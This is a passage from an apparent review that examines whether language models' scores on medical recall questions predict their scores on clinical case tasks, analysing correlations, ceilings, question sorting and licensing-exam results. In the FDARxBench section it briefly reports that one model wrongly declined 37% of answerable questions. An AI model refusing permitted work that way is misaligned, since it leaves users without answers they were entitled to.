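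Open-ended tasks add errors in marking. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,756 cases from online medical communities and used a language model to mark the answers against a rubric for each case. On a sample of 50 cases, the model's scores correlated at 0.54 with those of two physicians. The correlation was 0.26 when the same model gave an overall mark without a rubric. These correlations are for individual cases. A model's final score averages thousands of cases, so random marking errors largely cancel out, but consistent biases remain, such as the bias towards long answers that Yan and colleagues found in marking without a rubric.

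Researchers can estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This works only if the reliabilities are accurate. With reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.8 would give an estimate of 1.19, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

### Ceilings and floors

A test reaches its ceiling when scores are so close to full marks that it no longer separates models. Suppose model B makes three-quarters as many errors as model A on a test of 1,270 questions, the number of MedQA questions that *Medmarks* uses. If A scores 50%, B scores 62.5%, and the gap is more than six times its chance error. If A scores 96%, B scores 97%, and the gap is only 1.4 times its chance error, which makes it hard to distinguish from luck.

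A ceiling can also make the relationship nonlinear. If five models had recall scores of 70%, 85%, 93%, 96% and 97% and case scores of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%, their order would be the same on both tests, so Spearman's correlation would be 1. Pearson's would be 0.92, because the recall scores bunch together at the top while the case scores keep rising.

Very hard tests also bunch scores together, but near the bottom of the scale. On an easy test of medical coding in *Medmarks*, the large models averaged 94.5% and the smallest group 41.4%. On MedXpertQA, a set of specialist questions with about ten options each, the same groups averaged roughly 29% and 15%. Comparing an easy recall test with a very hard case test could give a low correlation because each test distinguishes among models in a different range of ability.

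### Shared answer format

Some models are better than others at eliminating wrong options or giving an answer in the required form. If both tests use multiple choice, this skill raises the correlation between them. Let *m* be the share of the variation in each test's scores that comes from skill with the format, and assume that this skill is unrelated to skill with the content. Then

*r* with the same format = (1 − *m*) × *r* of the content + *m*

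If the content correlates at 0.5 and *m* is 0.3, two multiple-choice tests will correlate at 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. If one of the tests is open-ended and requires an unrelated format skill, the 0.3 is no longer added and the correlation is 0.35.

Haznitrama and colleagues' results suggest that answer format can have a large effect on scores. They gave models 200 abstract pattern puzzles in text form, once with eight answer options and once with none. Without options, GPT-5's score rose from 54% to 60.5%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 56% to 38.5% and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 69% to 55.5%. This moved GPT-5 from last of the three to first. The researchers singled out these models as examples, so the typical effect may be smaller.

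Because CPsyExam's two parts share their formats, some of the high correlation between them may reflect skill at answering exam questions.

### Number of independent models

A correlation from a few models is very uncertain. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval is to convert *r* to

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(*n* − 3), where *n* is the number of models, and convert both ends back. For a correlation of 0.8 over 12 models, the interval runs from 0.42 to 0.94.

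The formula assumes that the models are independent, but leaderboards often list one model several times. If the 12 entries were four models at three nearly identical settings each, the effective *n* would be closer to 4. The interval would then run from about −0.70 to almost 1, which is too wide to show whether the correlation is positive or negative.

*Medmarks* lists eight text-only versions of one Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, which differ in whether they reason before answering and in how much their parameters have been compressed. The four versions without reasoning have almost the same score. Zhu checked whether such near-duplicates affected the main prediction result by keeping only one configuration of each model. This reduced the sample from 96 to 89, and the result hardly changed.

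Small samples can also make two abilities look unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that the two skills are "nearly independent". The paper accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common. If this correlation is based on only five models, its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.87 to 0.89.

### A negative correlation in FDARxBench

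Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *FDARxBench*, report one of the more striking results against a link between factual and applied performance. They worked with reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration to build 17,223 questions about drug labels, the long official documents that describe how to use a drug. Factual questions, such as one about the recommended starting dose, draw on one section of a label, while "multi-hop" questions require information from two.

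Across ten models, multi-hop scores correlated at −0.41 with MedQA scores. Xiong and colleagues argue that the two measure distinct abilities, because MedQA rewards memorised clinical knowledge while multi-hop questions require inference from a text. They advise caution because the sample is small.

The caution seems more justified than the conclusion, because the 95% interval runs from about −0.83 to 0.30, so a moderate positive correlation is possible. If the true correlation were zero, about one in eight studies of this size would find a correlation of −0.41 or lower.

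The result is weaker still because MedQA scores were close to the maximum. A fitted straight line passes through the averages, so the line Xiong and colleagues published implies an average MedQA score of about 93%, if they used all ten models' scores with the full label provided. Nine of the ten models also had multi-hop scores in a narrow range, between 34% and 47%. Neither problem would by itself turn a strong positive correlation negative, but both make it more likely that chance would.

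The line's slope is also hard to reconcile with the reported MedQA scores. It implies that they had a standard deviation of about 19 points. With an average of 93%, that would require one model at about 40% and the other nine at about 99%, but the paper gives 97% as the best score. The calculation may have used fewer than ten models. With seven, the interval would be −0.89 to 0.50.

The multi-hop scores had almost no correlation with other benchmarks either, including a difficult academic exam (0.12) and a test of professional tasks (−0.02). This suggests that something unusual affected the multi-hop scores in general, rather than their relationship to medical knowledge in particular. One possible cause is how willing each model was to answer. GPT-5.2 wrongly declined to answer 37% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 21% for Qwen3-32B, which had the highest score. When Xiong and colleagues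 supplied only the relevant passages, both models scored about 80%.

The benchmark's own factual questions are a better comparison, because they share a format and subject with the multi-hop ones. The published scores for the ten models give these correlations:

| What the model received | Correlation between factual and multi-hop scores |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.87 |
| The relevant passages | 0.74 |
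| The full label | 0.57 |

All three correlations are positive, though the last falls to 0.38 without the weakest model. Multi-hop questions also differ somewhat from case questions. One requires the model to compare a drug's peak blood level with the strength of its oral solution, which involves combining two facts but no judgment about a patient.

### Multiple-choice and open-ended scores in Medmarks

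*Medmarks* has 30 benchmarks and tested 61 models in 71 configurations. One part has tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly multiple choice. The other has open-ended tasks, such as answering patients' questions and writing clinical notes, and language models grade the responses. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two parts, but it gives results on both for 12 models. Each score is a win rate, the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins, averaged across benchmarks with larger benchmarks given more weight.

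| Model | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 66.3% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.6% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| GLM 4.7 | 62.0% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 60.3% | 51.6% |
| Baichuan M3 235B | 59.8% | 56.8% |
| gpt-oss 120b | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 55.9% | 41.3% |
| Baichuan M2 32B | 55.2% | 47.6% |
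| gpt-oss 20b | 53.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.2% | 36.3% |

Across all models, the correlation is 0.63 (interval 0.09 to 0.89), and Spearman's correlation is 0.55. Among the eight models that score highest on checkable tasks, the correlation is −0.15 (interval −0.77 to 0.62). Scores on checkable tasks therefore separate strong models from weak ones but are little help in choosing among the strong ones.

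The correlation depends heavily on one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which came first on checkable tasks and eighth on open-ended ones. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.78. The 12 models also cover a narrow range of checkable-task scores, since 33 of the 71 configurations scored lower than all of them. A sample with a wider range would probably give a higher correlation.

Grading may also have affected the ranking. GPT-5 mini was one of the judges on most open-ended tasks, and the two GPT-5 models ranked first and second. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview did badly even though many of the tasks also had a Gemini judge, so bias toward a judge's own model family can't fully explain the ranking.

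The table also shows that a model can improve on open-ended tasks without improving on checkable ones. Baichuan M3 is a version of Qwen3 235B Thinking with further medical training. It scored 5 points higher than the original on open-ended tasks and slightly lower on checkable ones, so a developer who looked only at the checkable tasks would have missed the improvement.

These figures don't directly compare recall with case analysis, because the checkable part includes MedQA's vignettes and medical calculations as well as factual questions. The two parts also differ in format and content.

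### Correlation across models and across questions

The correlations so far are calculated across models. They don't show whether a model that knows a particular fact can solve the cases that depend on it. Testing that requires a comparison across questions.

Suppose a test covers 100 topics, with one recall question and one case question on each, and a model gets 80 recall questions and 60 case questions right. If knowing the fact makes no difference to the case, the model should get both questions right on about 48 topics. If it can solve a case only when it knows the fact, it will get both right on 60. The correlation across topics is 0 in the first situation and 0.61 in the second, but the model's total scores are the same in both. A correlation across models uses only the totals, so it can't distinguish the two situations. Alaa and colleagues came closer to a comparison across questions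 by matching exam questions to patients.

LiveMedBench compared models' scores in each pair of 38 medical specialties and found both high and low correlations. Cardiology, infectious disease, haematology and lung medicine correlated with one another at more than 0.9, so a model that did well in one usually did well in the others. Pathology and radiation oncology had lower correlations with the rest, from which Yan and colleagues infer that general diagnostic skill doesn't automatically transfer to such fields. However, some specialties have far fewer cases than others, which makes their scores less reliable and would lower their correlations even if skill did transfer.

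Yan and colleagues also compared the 100 cases on which each of six models did worst. For each pair of models, they divided the number of cases on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.24, which means that two models typically shared about 39 of their 100 worst cases. Two random lists of 100 from the 2,756 cases would share only about four, so there must be many cases that are hard for several models at once. Yan and colleagues nevertheless consider the overlap low and conclude that the models have different weaknesses.

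Shared topic difficulty can inflate a correlation measured across questions, much as overall ability inflates one measured across models. If a topic is rare in training data, a model may fail both the recall question and the case question about it, even if knowing the missing fact would not have solved the case.

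## Medical exam questions sorted by type, and how models score on each

Comparing a model's recall score with its case score requires first sorting the questions into the two types. CPsyExam has a separate part for each type. Most medical benchmarks mix them, and researchers who have tried to separate them disagree widely about which questions belong to which type.

### Ways of sorting questions

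The easiest way to sort exam questions by type is to follow the exam's own divisions. Japan's medical licensing exam, for example, separates general questions from clinical ones and gives them different marks in some sections. Experts can also label each question, but this is slow and the labels depend on the expert.

A third method sorts questions by Bloom's six levels, which in the 2001 revision are remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. Recall questions belong at the bottom and case questions higher up. In *Automated Analysis of Learning Outcomes and Exam Questions Based on Bloom's Taxonomy*, Kumar, Gulwani and Singh (2025) found that a simple program trained on labelled examples sorted questions with 94% accuracy, while the best language models, used without such training, reached 72% to 73%. It is unclear how well such results carry over to questions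 from other sources. *Cross-Dataset Bloom Question Classification* (2026) describes systematic tests of language models on several datasets as still limited.

The fourth method is to train a classifier, a program that assigns items to categories, on labeled medical questions. *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models* (Thapa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 11 benchmarks.

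How MedQA questions are classified depends on the method used. Jin and colleagues counted questions that describe a patient, while Thapa and colleagues looked for questions that need several steps of inference. *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* (2025) used GPT-4o to assign Bloom's levels. In *Evaluating LLMs Across Multi-Cognitive Levels*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) sorted questions by format, treating ordinary multiple-choice questions as tests of basic knowledge.

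| Sorted by | Method | Result for MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Hand-sorted sample of 100 US questions | 98% case questions |
| Thapa and colleagues | Trained classifier | 65% reasoning-heavy |
| *Dissecting Role Cognition in Medical LLMs via Neuronal Ablation* | Bloom's levels, assigned by GPT-4o | Mostly remembering and understanding |
| Zhou and colleagues | Question format | All at the lowest of three levels |

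A model's MedQA score could therefore count as a case score in one study and a recall score in another.

### A classifier trained on MedXpertQA

The classifier was trained on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult questions that Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) selected from US licensing exams, specialist board exams and other sources. They started with 37,543 questions and kept 4,460, of which about 2,450 are text only. They discarded questions that most people answered correctly, and any question that one of their weaker test models got right in all four attempts. They also had language models reword the questions and write extra wrong answers, so that each text question has ten options.

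Each question is labeled "Reasoning" if it requires complex reasoning, or "Understanding" if it mainly tests knowledge or, where there is a picture, perception. This use of "Understanding" differs from the one in Bloom's taxonomy.

GPT-4o assigned these labels, guided by expert-written answers and explanations, although Thapa and colleagues describe them as expert labels. Human experts then reviewed 890 questions and found 39 wrong labels, or about 4%. The true rate of disagreement is probably higher, because reviewers may accept a plausible label that they would not have chosen themselves.

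Thapa and colleagues trained PubMedBERT, a small language model specialised in biomedical text, on all but 200 of the text questions. Their final test used 100 of the remaining questions, half with each label, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. A medical expert also labelled the same 100 questions independently.

| Method | Agreement with the MedXpertQA labels |
|---|---|
| Trained classifier | 81% |
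| Medical expert | 79% |
| Number of words in the question | 72% |

The classifier matched the expert, but even a rule based only on question length was right 72% of the time, because reasoning questions tend to contain longer vignettes. With 100 questions, the chance error on each figure is about 4 points. The expert's 79% suggests that the boundary between question types is unclear to people, so a better classifier might not raise agreement much.

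The classifier agreed with an expert on 85% of 100 questions from other benchmarks. Thapa and colleagues then applied it to all 12,609 questions in the 11 benchmarks and found that only 32.8% were reasoning-heavy. They concluded that these benchmarks test clinical reasoning less than people assume.

The share of questions classified as reasoning-heavy depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. It was 98% for MedBullets, a set of clinical practice questions, but 4% for PubMedQA, whose questions come from research articles. MedMCQA, drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, supplied a third of all the questions, and the classifier marked only 9% of MedMCQA's questions as reasoning-heavy. Without MedMCQA, the overall share would be 45%.

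### What wrong labels do to the scores

Suppose a model correctly answers 70% of the questions that test knowledge and 50% of those that test reasoning. The two groups are equal in size, but the classifier puts 20% of each in the wrong group. The model will then score 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66% on the questions labelled "knowledge" and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54% on those labelled "reasoning", so the measured gap will be 12 points instead of the true 20.

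More generally, if *a* is the share of wrong questions in the group labelled "knowledge" and *b* the share in the group labelled "reasoning", then

observed gap = true gap × (1 − *a* − *b*)

The formula assumes that mislabelled questions are typical of the group they really belong to. Borderline questions are probably the easiest to mislabel, and a model's scores on them may differ less between the two groups. If so, mislabelling would shrink the gap by less than the formula predicts.

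Wrong labels also raise the correlation between the two scores, because each group contains some of the other's questions. Suppose knowledge and reasoning scores vary equally across models and are uncorrelated. If 20% of each group is mislabelled, the covariance of the two observed scores is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 times the true variance, and each observed score has 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 times the true variance. The observed correlation is therefore 0.32/0.68, or 0.47. If the true correlation were 0.5, the observed one would be 0.79. Poor sorting can therefore make a recall score seem to predict both the level of case scores and the ranking of models better than it does.

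### Vignettes that hide a recall question

Some questions include patient details that the candidate can largely ignore. In one of Thapa and colleagues' examples, a 47-year-old woman has had three weeks of thirst and frequent urination. The vignette includes her medical history, medication, smoking habits, temperature, blood pressure and six laboratory results. The question is which test is most appropriate to screen her for nephropathy (kidney disease). A candidate who remembers that doctors usually screen for it by comparing albumin with creatinine in the urine can answer from the last sentence alone. The expert labelled this a knowledge question, but the classifier labelled it reasoning.

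The classifier also makes the opposite mistake. In one question, a boy has bleeding gums and bleeding into his joints, as do two of his uncles, and candidates must name the clotting factor he lacks. The expert labeled this reasoning because candidates must first work out the disease. The classifier labeled it knowledge, perhaps because the question is only a few lines long.

A MedQA question reproduced by Zuo and colleagues is even further from a clinical case. It begins with a three-month-old boy who turned blue and went limp for two minutes, then describes a study of 75 infants who had such episodes and 75 similar infants who had not. It asks how the researchers controlled for confounding, and the answer is matching, a term from statistics. Someone who sorts questions by whether they mention a patient could count this one as a case question.

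Hidden recall questions have the same effect as wrong labels. They make the case score partly a measure of recall, which raises its correlation with the recall score. Researchers could look for these questions by removing the vignette and checking whether models still choose the right option.

### Similar rankings, and a gap that depends on the benchmarks

Thapa and colleagues tested five general-purpose models on the sorted questions.

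| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 68.2% | 53.6% | 14.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.7% | 58.9% | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 73.0% | 58.5% | 14.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.3% | 64.3% | 11.0 |
| o4-mini | 77.0% | 68.9% | 8.1 |

The correlation between the two scores is 0.97, but with only five models, the 95% interval runs from 0.57 to almost 1. Only GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B rank differently on the two scores, and they are less than half a point apart on both. With the 12 medical models that Thapa and colleagues also tested, the correlation across all 17 is 0.98, although several of these are versions of the same underlying model.

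Models' scores on knowledge questions appear to predict how they rank on reasoning questions, but not how high they score. Every model scored 8 to 15 points lower on reasoning questions than on knowledge questions, which Thapa and colleagues take as evidence that models reason less well than they recall.

But the two groups of questions come from different mixes of benchmarks. MedXpertQA, which was designed to be hard, supplies 40% of the reasoning questions and only 9% of the knowledge questions. The next table compares the two types of question within each benchmark that has at least 100 of each type. Its last two entries are questions from *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

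| Benchmark | Share marked reasoning | GPT-4o, knowledge | GPT-4o, reasoning | o4-mini, knowledge | o4-mini, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65% | 91.1 | 86.9 | 94.8 | 92.1 |
| MedMCQA | 9% | 77.9 | 74.8 | 81.0 | 77.9 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 12% | 81.7 | 88.8 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| MedXpertQA | 68% | 27.7 | 25.8 | 41.7 | 45.0 |
| Lancet | 32% | 73.3 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 80.2 |
| NEJM | 45% | 74.2 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 88.7 |

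GPT-4o and o4-mini each did better on reasoning questions in three of the six benchmarks. If both question types have the same mix of benchmarks, with each benchmark weighted by its size, their scores differ by no more than about 1 point for any of the five models. The correlation remains very high, at 0.98.

Adding the other five benchmarks makes the result less stable, because some have very few questions of one type (MedBullets has only seven knowledge questions). With all 11 included, the gap ranges from about −2 to 5 points, depending on the model and the mix. Wrong labels could also be hiding a real difference within each benchmark, but most of the published gap seems to reflect the difficulty of MedXpertQA rather than a general weakness in reasoning.

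Zuo and colleagues' MedXpertQA scores show the same pattern. The 18 models averaged 24.2% on the text questions labelled "Understanding" and 23.4% on those labelled "Reasoning", and the two scores correlate at 0.96. Among the 14 models that scored below 27% on both, the correlation falls to 0.68, as expected with a narrower range of scores. People preparing for licensing exams scored 45.4% and 41.7%, a slightly larger gap than the average model's.

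However, MedXpertQA's filtering may have narrowed the gap between question types. If recall questions were easier for models to begin with, the filtering would have removed more of them and left the hard ones. A small gap on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence of a small gap on ordinary exams.

### Do gains on one type carry over to the other?

Thapa and colleagues also changed how they prompted and trained models, so their results bear on the claim about shared gains. They first asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to think step by step before answering. Its knowledge score rose from 48.4% to 56.9% and its reasoning score from 36.0% to 40.7%. Knowledge questions benefited more, though one might have expected the opposite. The same pattern appears within MedQA, where the model gained 19 points on knowledge questions and 8 on reasoning questions, so the different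 mix of benchmarks doesn't explain it. Perhaps many questions that the classifier labels as knowledge still require some reasoning.

They then trained a version of the same model that already had medical training on 7,627 difficult questions, which were mostly knowledge questions in some runs and reasoning questions in others. They also compared supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, with reinforcement learning, in which it tries to answer and receives a reward when it succeeds.

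| Further training | Knowledge | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, knowledge questions | 60.1% | 47.1% |
| Imitation, reasoning questions | 60.5% | 49.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, knowledge questions | 62.7% | 48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning questions | 63.6% | 49.0% |

In imitation training, only the reasoning questions helped, and they raised only the reasoning score. In reinforcement learning, either set of questions raised both scores, and the reasoning set raised the knowledge score more than the knowledge set did. Whether gains carry over from one type of question to the other therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the content. But the differences are small. The 95% intervals for similar models are about ±1 point for knowledge and ±1.5 for reasoning, so a 2-point change in one run is weak evidence.

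Results are more mixed for models that generate a long chain of reasoning before they answer. On MedXpertQA, DeepSeek-R1 scored 12 points higher than DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from, on "Understanding" questions and 14 points higher on "Reasoning" questions. An early version of QwQ-32B scored 3 points lower than its starting model, Qwen2.5-32B, on "Understanding" questions but 5 points higher on "Reasoning" questions.

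### Rewriting the same questions

Zhou and colleagues rewrote exam questions instead of sorting them. They turned each of 3,611 multiple-choice questions from MedQA and MedMCQA into six new ones that draw on the same knowledge. In some, the model judges whether a statement is true. In others, it checks a given answer and chooses a better one if that answer is wrong. In the rest, it decides whether the right answer is among the options. Zhou and colleagues regard these questions as the middle of three levels, between basic knowledge and diagnosing patients from hospital records.

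The three formats differ in how easy they are to guess, so the scores need adjusting:

adjusted score = (accuracy − accuracy from guessing) / (1 − accuracy from guessing)

Scores are scaled so that guessing gives 0% and full marks give 100%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both scored 78% on the MedQA questions in their original format, but GPT-4o fell to 57% and DeepSeek-V3 to 45% when the questions were rewritten in new formats. Across the 30 general-purpose models with published scores, which ranged from very weak to strong, the correlation between original and rewritten scores is still 0.97.

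This design keeps the subject matter the same, which sorting questions by type can't do. But most of the drop in scores comes from one format, in which the model has to say whether the right answer is present. Averaged over both sources, GPT-4o scored 22% on that format, compared with 71% on the original questions, 66% when it had to check and correct an answer, and 59% on true-or-false statements. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6% on the same format. Noticing that every option is wrong may be a useful clinical skill, but it is different from analysing a case. Many of the original MedQA questions also already contained a vignette.

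People found the rewritten questions harder too. Zhou and colleagues gave a sample of 100 questions from all three levels to four licensed clinicians, who got 69% right at the first level, 54% at the second and 24% at the third. The higher levels are therefore harder in general, and a model's lower score on them doesn't by itself show a weakness specific to models.

### Licensing exams in 2025 and 2026

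Studies of newer models mostly use the exams' own question types. In *Performance benchmarking of LLMs on Chinese national medical licensing education*, Tang, Chen and Wang (2026) tested six models in May 2025 on 198 practice questions for China's licensing exam, in Chinese and in English. Of these questions, 76 were on basic knowledge, 62 were on cases, and 60 were in groups that share one list of options, such as five diagnoses. The models did significantly better on basic knowledge than on either other type.

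The difference in scores between question types varied a lot from model to model. In Chinese, GPT-4o scored 88% on basic knowledge, 82% on cases and 72% on the shared-option questions, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 95% on the shared-option questions. The individual scores are unreliable because the samples were small. GPT-4o's basic knowledge score rose from 88% to 97% when Tang and colleagues gave it the same questions in English, a change as large as many of the differences between question types.

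The gap was wider on a specialist exam. *Evaluation of large language models in rheumatology and clinical immunology* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 2,829 practice questions for a Chinese qualification in the field, which deals with diseases of the joints and immune system. On average, the models scored 85% on basic medical knowledge and 76% on professional practice, which includes interpreting test results and choosing a treatment. Wang and colleagues conclude that models remain limited in complex clinical applications.

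There were 517 basic questions but only 44 practice questions, so each practice question is worth 2.3 percentage points of the practice score. All 11 models answered the same 44, and a few unusually hard ones would have lowered every model's practice score. The average gap is therefore much less certain than one would expect from 11 models.

The correlation between basic and practice scores is 0.90 across the 11 models, but 0.64 without two weak ones from Google's Gemma family. GPT-4.1 came eighth on basic knowledge and tied for first on practice. The best and worst practice scores among the nine stronger models differ by only five questions, so this difference in rank could easily be luck.

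Multiple-choice questions might also hide a gap between factual recall and case analysis, because the right answer is among the options. In *HIVMedQA*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2025) removed the options and had ten models write short answers to questions about HIV. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and rated it from 1 to 5 on qualities including comprehension, reasoning and knowledge recall. There were 11 basic questions, such as how doctors diagnose HIV, 10 questions from the first stage of the US licensing exam and 21 complex vignettes from its later stages. Nine of the ten models scored lower on the vignettes than on the basic questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about the same on both.

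GPT-4o rated each answer for both recall and reasoning. Averaged over all the models except one very small one, the scores were 4.06 for recall and 3.59 for reasoning. Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues infer that reasoning is harder for models than recall, but the gap may partly reflect how strictly GPT-4o applied each scale. The drop in scores from basic questions to vignettes is better evidence, although it comes from only 32 questions.

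On Japan's medical licensing exam, leading models now do almost as well on clinical questions as on general ones. Liu, Okuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, gave four leading models of August 2025 the full 2025 exam and almost all of the 2019 exam. They report that all four did better on general questions than on clinical ones, and that three scored about 99% on general questions.

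Those combined percentages are wrong because they are based on 293 general and 497 clinical questions, while the text and the yearly results give 300 and 493. The scores below use the correct totals.

| Model | General | Clinical |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.7% | 96.1% |
| Grok 4 | 96.7% | 94.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.3% | 97.8% |

Two of the four models did better on clinical questions. Liu and colleagues report Grok 4's gap as statistically significant, but it shrinks to a size that chance could explain. The direction of the gap also depends on the exam year, with three models doing better on general questions in 2025 and three doing better on clinical questions in 2019.

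A general score of 96% was thus a good estimate of the clinical score for all four models. But the general scores didn't help rank the models, because the highest and lowest were only four questions apart out of 300. Models of this strength score near the maximum on the exam, and their remaining mistakes often had little to do with clinical judgment. Liu and colleagues could classify 78 of the 117 wrong answers. In 31, the model chose several options when the question allowed only one, in 32 it misread an image, and in just 15 it chose the wrong priority for a patient.

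## Medicine: from written exams to open cases and patients

Exam writers choose which symptoms a written case mentions, and the candidate usually makes one decision at a time from a short list of options. Doctors have to find out the symptoms, think of the options themselves and make several decisions in a row. Researchers have built tests of these tasks, and models generally score lower on them than on exams. There is much less evidence on whether models with higher exam scores also do better on these tasks.

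### Lower scores on practical tests

Gong, Bang and colleagues, in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, searched four databases through August 2025 and found 39 medical benchmarks. They classed 21 as knowledge-based, 15 as practice-based and three as mixed. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but only 45% to 69% on practice-based tests. Scores ranged from 85% to 93% for retrieving facts, 50% to 60% for clinical reasoning and 40% to 50% for safety.

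Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness". Their figures are good evidence against the claim that models perform at the same level on exams and practical tests, since a model with 87% on an exam is unlikely to score 87% on a practical test. But the figures don't show whether models that rank higher on exams also rank higher on practical tests. Calculating that correlation requires scores for the same models on both tests, and the review's ranges give the lowest and highest values from separate studies.

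The review's ranges are consistent with a correlation of either 1 or −1 between exam and practical scores. For example, suppose three models scored 84%, 87% and 90% on an exam. Practical scores of 45%, 57% and 69%, respectively, would give a correlation of 1, and the same practical scores in reverse order would give −1.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the tests measure success differently. OpenAI's HealthBench, introduced in 2025, has 5,000 simulated health conversations, with scoring criteria developed by 262 physicians from 26 specialties. A model's score is the share of the available points that its answers earn. The review gives a HealthBench score of 60%, but a correct answer could score that low if it left out several useful points. Gong and colleagues found the measures too varied to combine into a single estimate and judged that 10 of the 39 benchmarks had not reported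 their methods fully enough to assess.

The review also classes US licensing questions as knowledge-based, although nearly all of those in MedQA describe a patient. Its main comparison is therefore between written cases and more realistic tasks, a step further up Miller's pyramid than the comparison between recall and case questions.

The difference sometimes favors the models. Gong and colleagues note that in blinded comparisons, models consistently score higher than physicians on empathy, which a licensing exam barely tests.

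### Getting every step of a case right

One reason scores are lower on realistic tasks is that a model must get several decisions right. Suppose a case takes *k* decisions and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole case right with probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. At 90% per decision, it would complete only about 59% of five-decision cases without a mistake.

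The same arithmetic magnifies small differences between strong models. Two models that are right 95% and 99% of the time would be only four points apart on an exam, but over ten steps the first completes 60% of cases without a mistake and the second completes 90%.

*Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases* (Cha, Zhao and Zong, 2026) compared the two ways of scoring on China's medical licensing exam. It used 189 cases from the 2017 to 2021 exams, each with one vignette followed by two to four questions, for a total of 473 questions. A model passed a case only if it answered every question about it correctly. The table's last column shows the pass rate that Cha and colleagues calculated by assuming that mistakes within a case are independent.

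| Model | Questions right | Whole cases right | Expected if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.6% | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.8% | 71.4% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 83.5% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

The models rank in the same order on questions and on whole cases, with a correlation of 0.97, but this is nearly inevitable because both scores come from the same answers. The last two columns are more informative. They never differ by more than about 3 points, so the drop from questions to cases is roughly what multiplication predicts. These results show no sign that a whole case adds difficulty beyond that of its separate questions.

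Cha and colleagues also found that the gap between the two scores halved, from 26 points to 13, between the versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model's higher accuracy on single questions is enough to explain this as well. The smaller model got 74.4% of the questions right. If its mistakes were independent, it would get about 48% of whole cases right, which matches its actual score.

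However, each question went to the model in a new conversation, so the study could not have detected one of the main ways a case can go wrong, which is that a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong treatment. A physician judged that 83% of the cases had questions that depended on earlier ones, and a model that had to build on its own answers might do worse on those later questions. But doctors can often correct an early mistake when a test result comes back, and scoring a case as all or nothing gives no credit for that.

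### Interviewing a simulated patient

CRAFT-MD, which researchers led by Harvard and Stanford published in January 2025, tests whether a model can gather the facts of a case for itself. According to Harvard Medical School, one language model plays the patient and answers questions in everyday language. The tested model interviews this patient and makes a diagnosis, another model grades the diagnosis, and human experts then evaluate the interviews. The researchers tested four models on 2,000 vignettes covering conditions common in primary care and 12 medical specialties.

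Diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on ordinary vignettes to 62.7% in conversations, according to Gong and colleagues. The models often failed to ask the right questions, missed important information and had trouble combining scattered details. They did better when given a summary of the conversation than in the conversation itself.

This comparison is cleaner than the one in the review because the interviews draw on the same kind of vignette as the written questions, so harder medical content is unlikely to explain the drop. Poor interviewing could explain it, but the simulated patient may also be unable to supply some of the facts in the vignette.

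Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, tried to separate these causes by adapting CRAFT-MD to diagnosis questions from a neurosurgery question bank. In some runs GPT-4o read the full vignette, in others it could only interview the patient, and in others it could interview the patient and request examination findings, scans and laboratory results from a separate program. The table shows its accuracy on the 218 questions that did not depend on an image.

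| Source of information | With answer options | Without answer options |
|---|---|---|
| Full vignette | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| Patient only | 60.9% | 30.3% |
| Patient and clinical findings | 67.4% | 61.8% |

Without answer options, GPT-4o scored 48 points lower when it could only interview the patient. Access to clinical findings restored about 31 of those points, so most of the loss came from missing findings. The remaining 17 points are a better estimate of how much the score drops when the model has to gather the information. In 11% of the patient-only cases, the simulated patient communicated in ways that didn't fit its condition, for example when the vignette suggested that the patient couldn't communicate.

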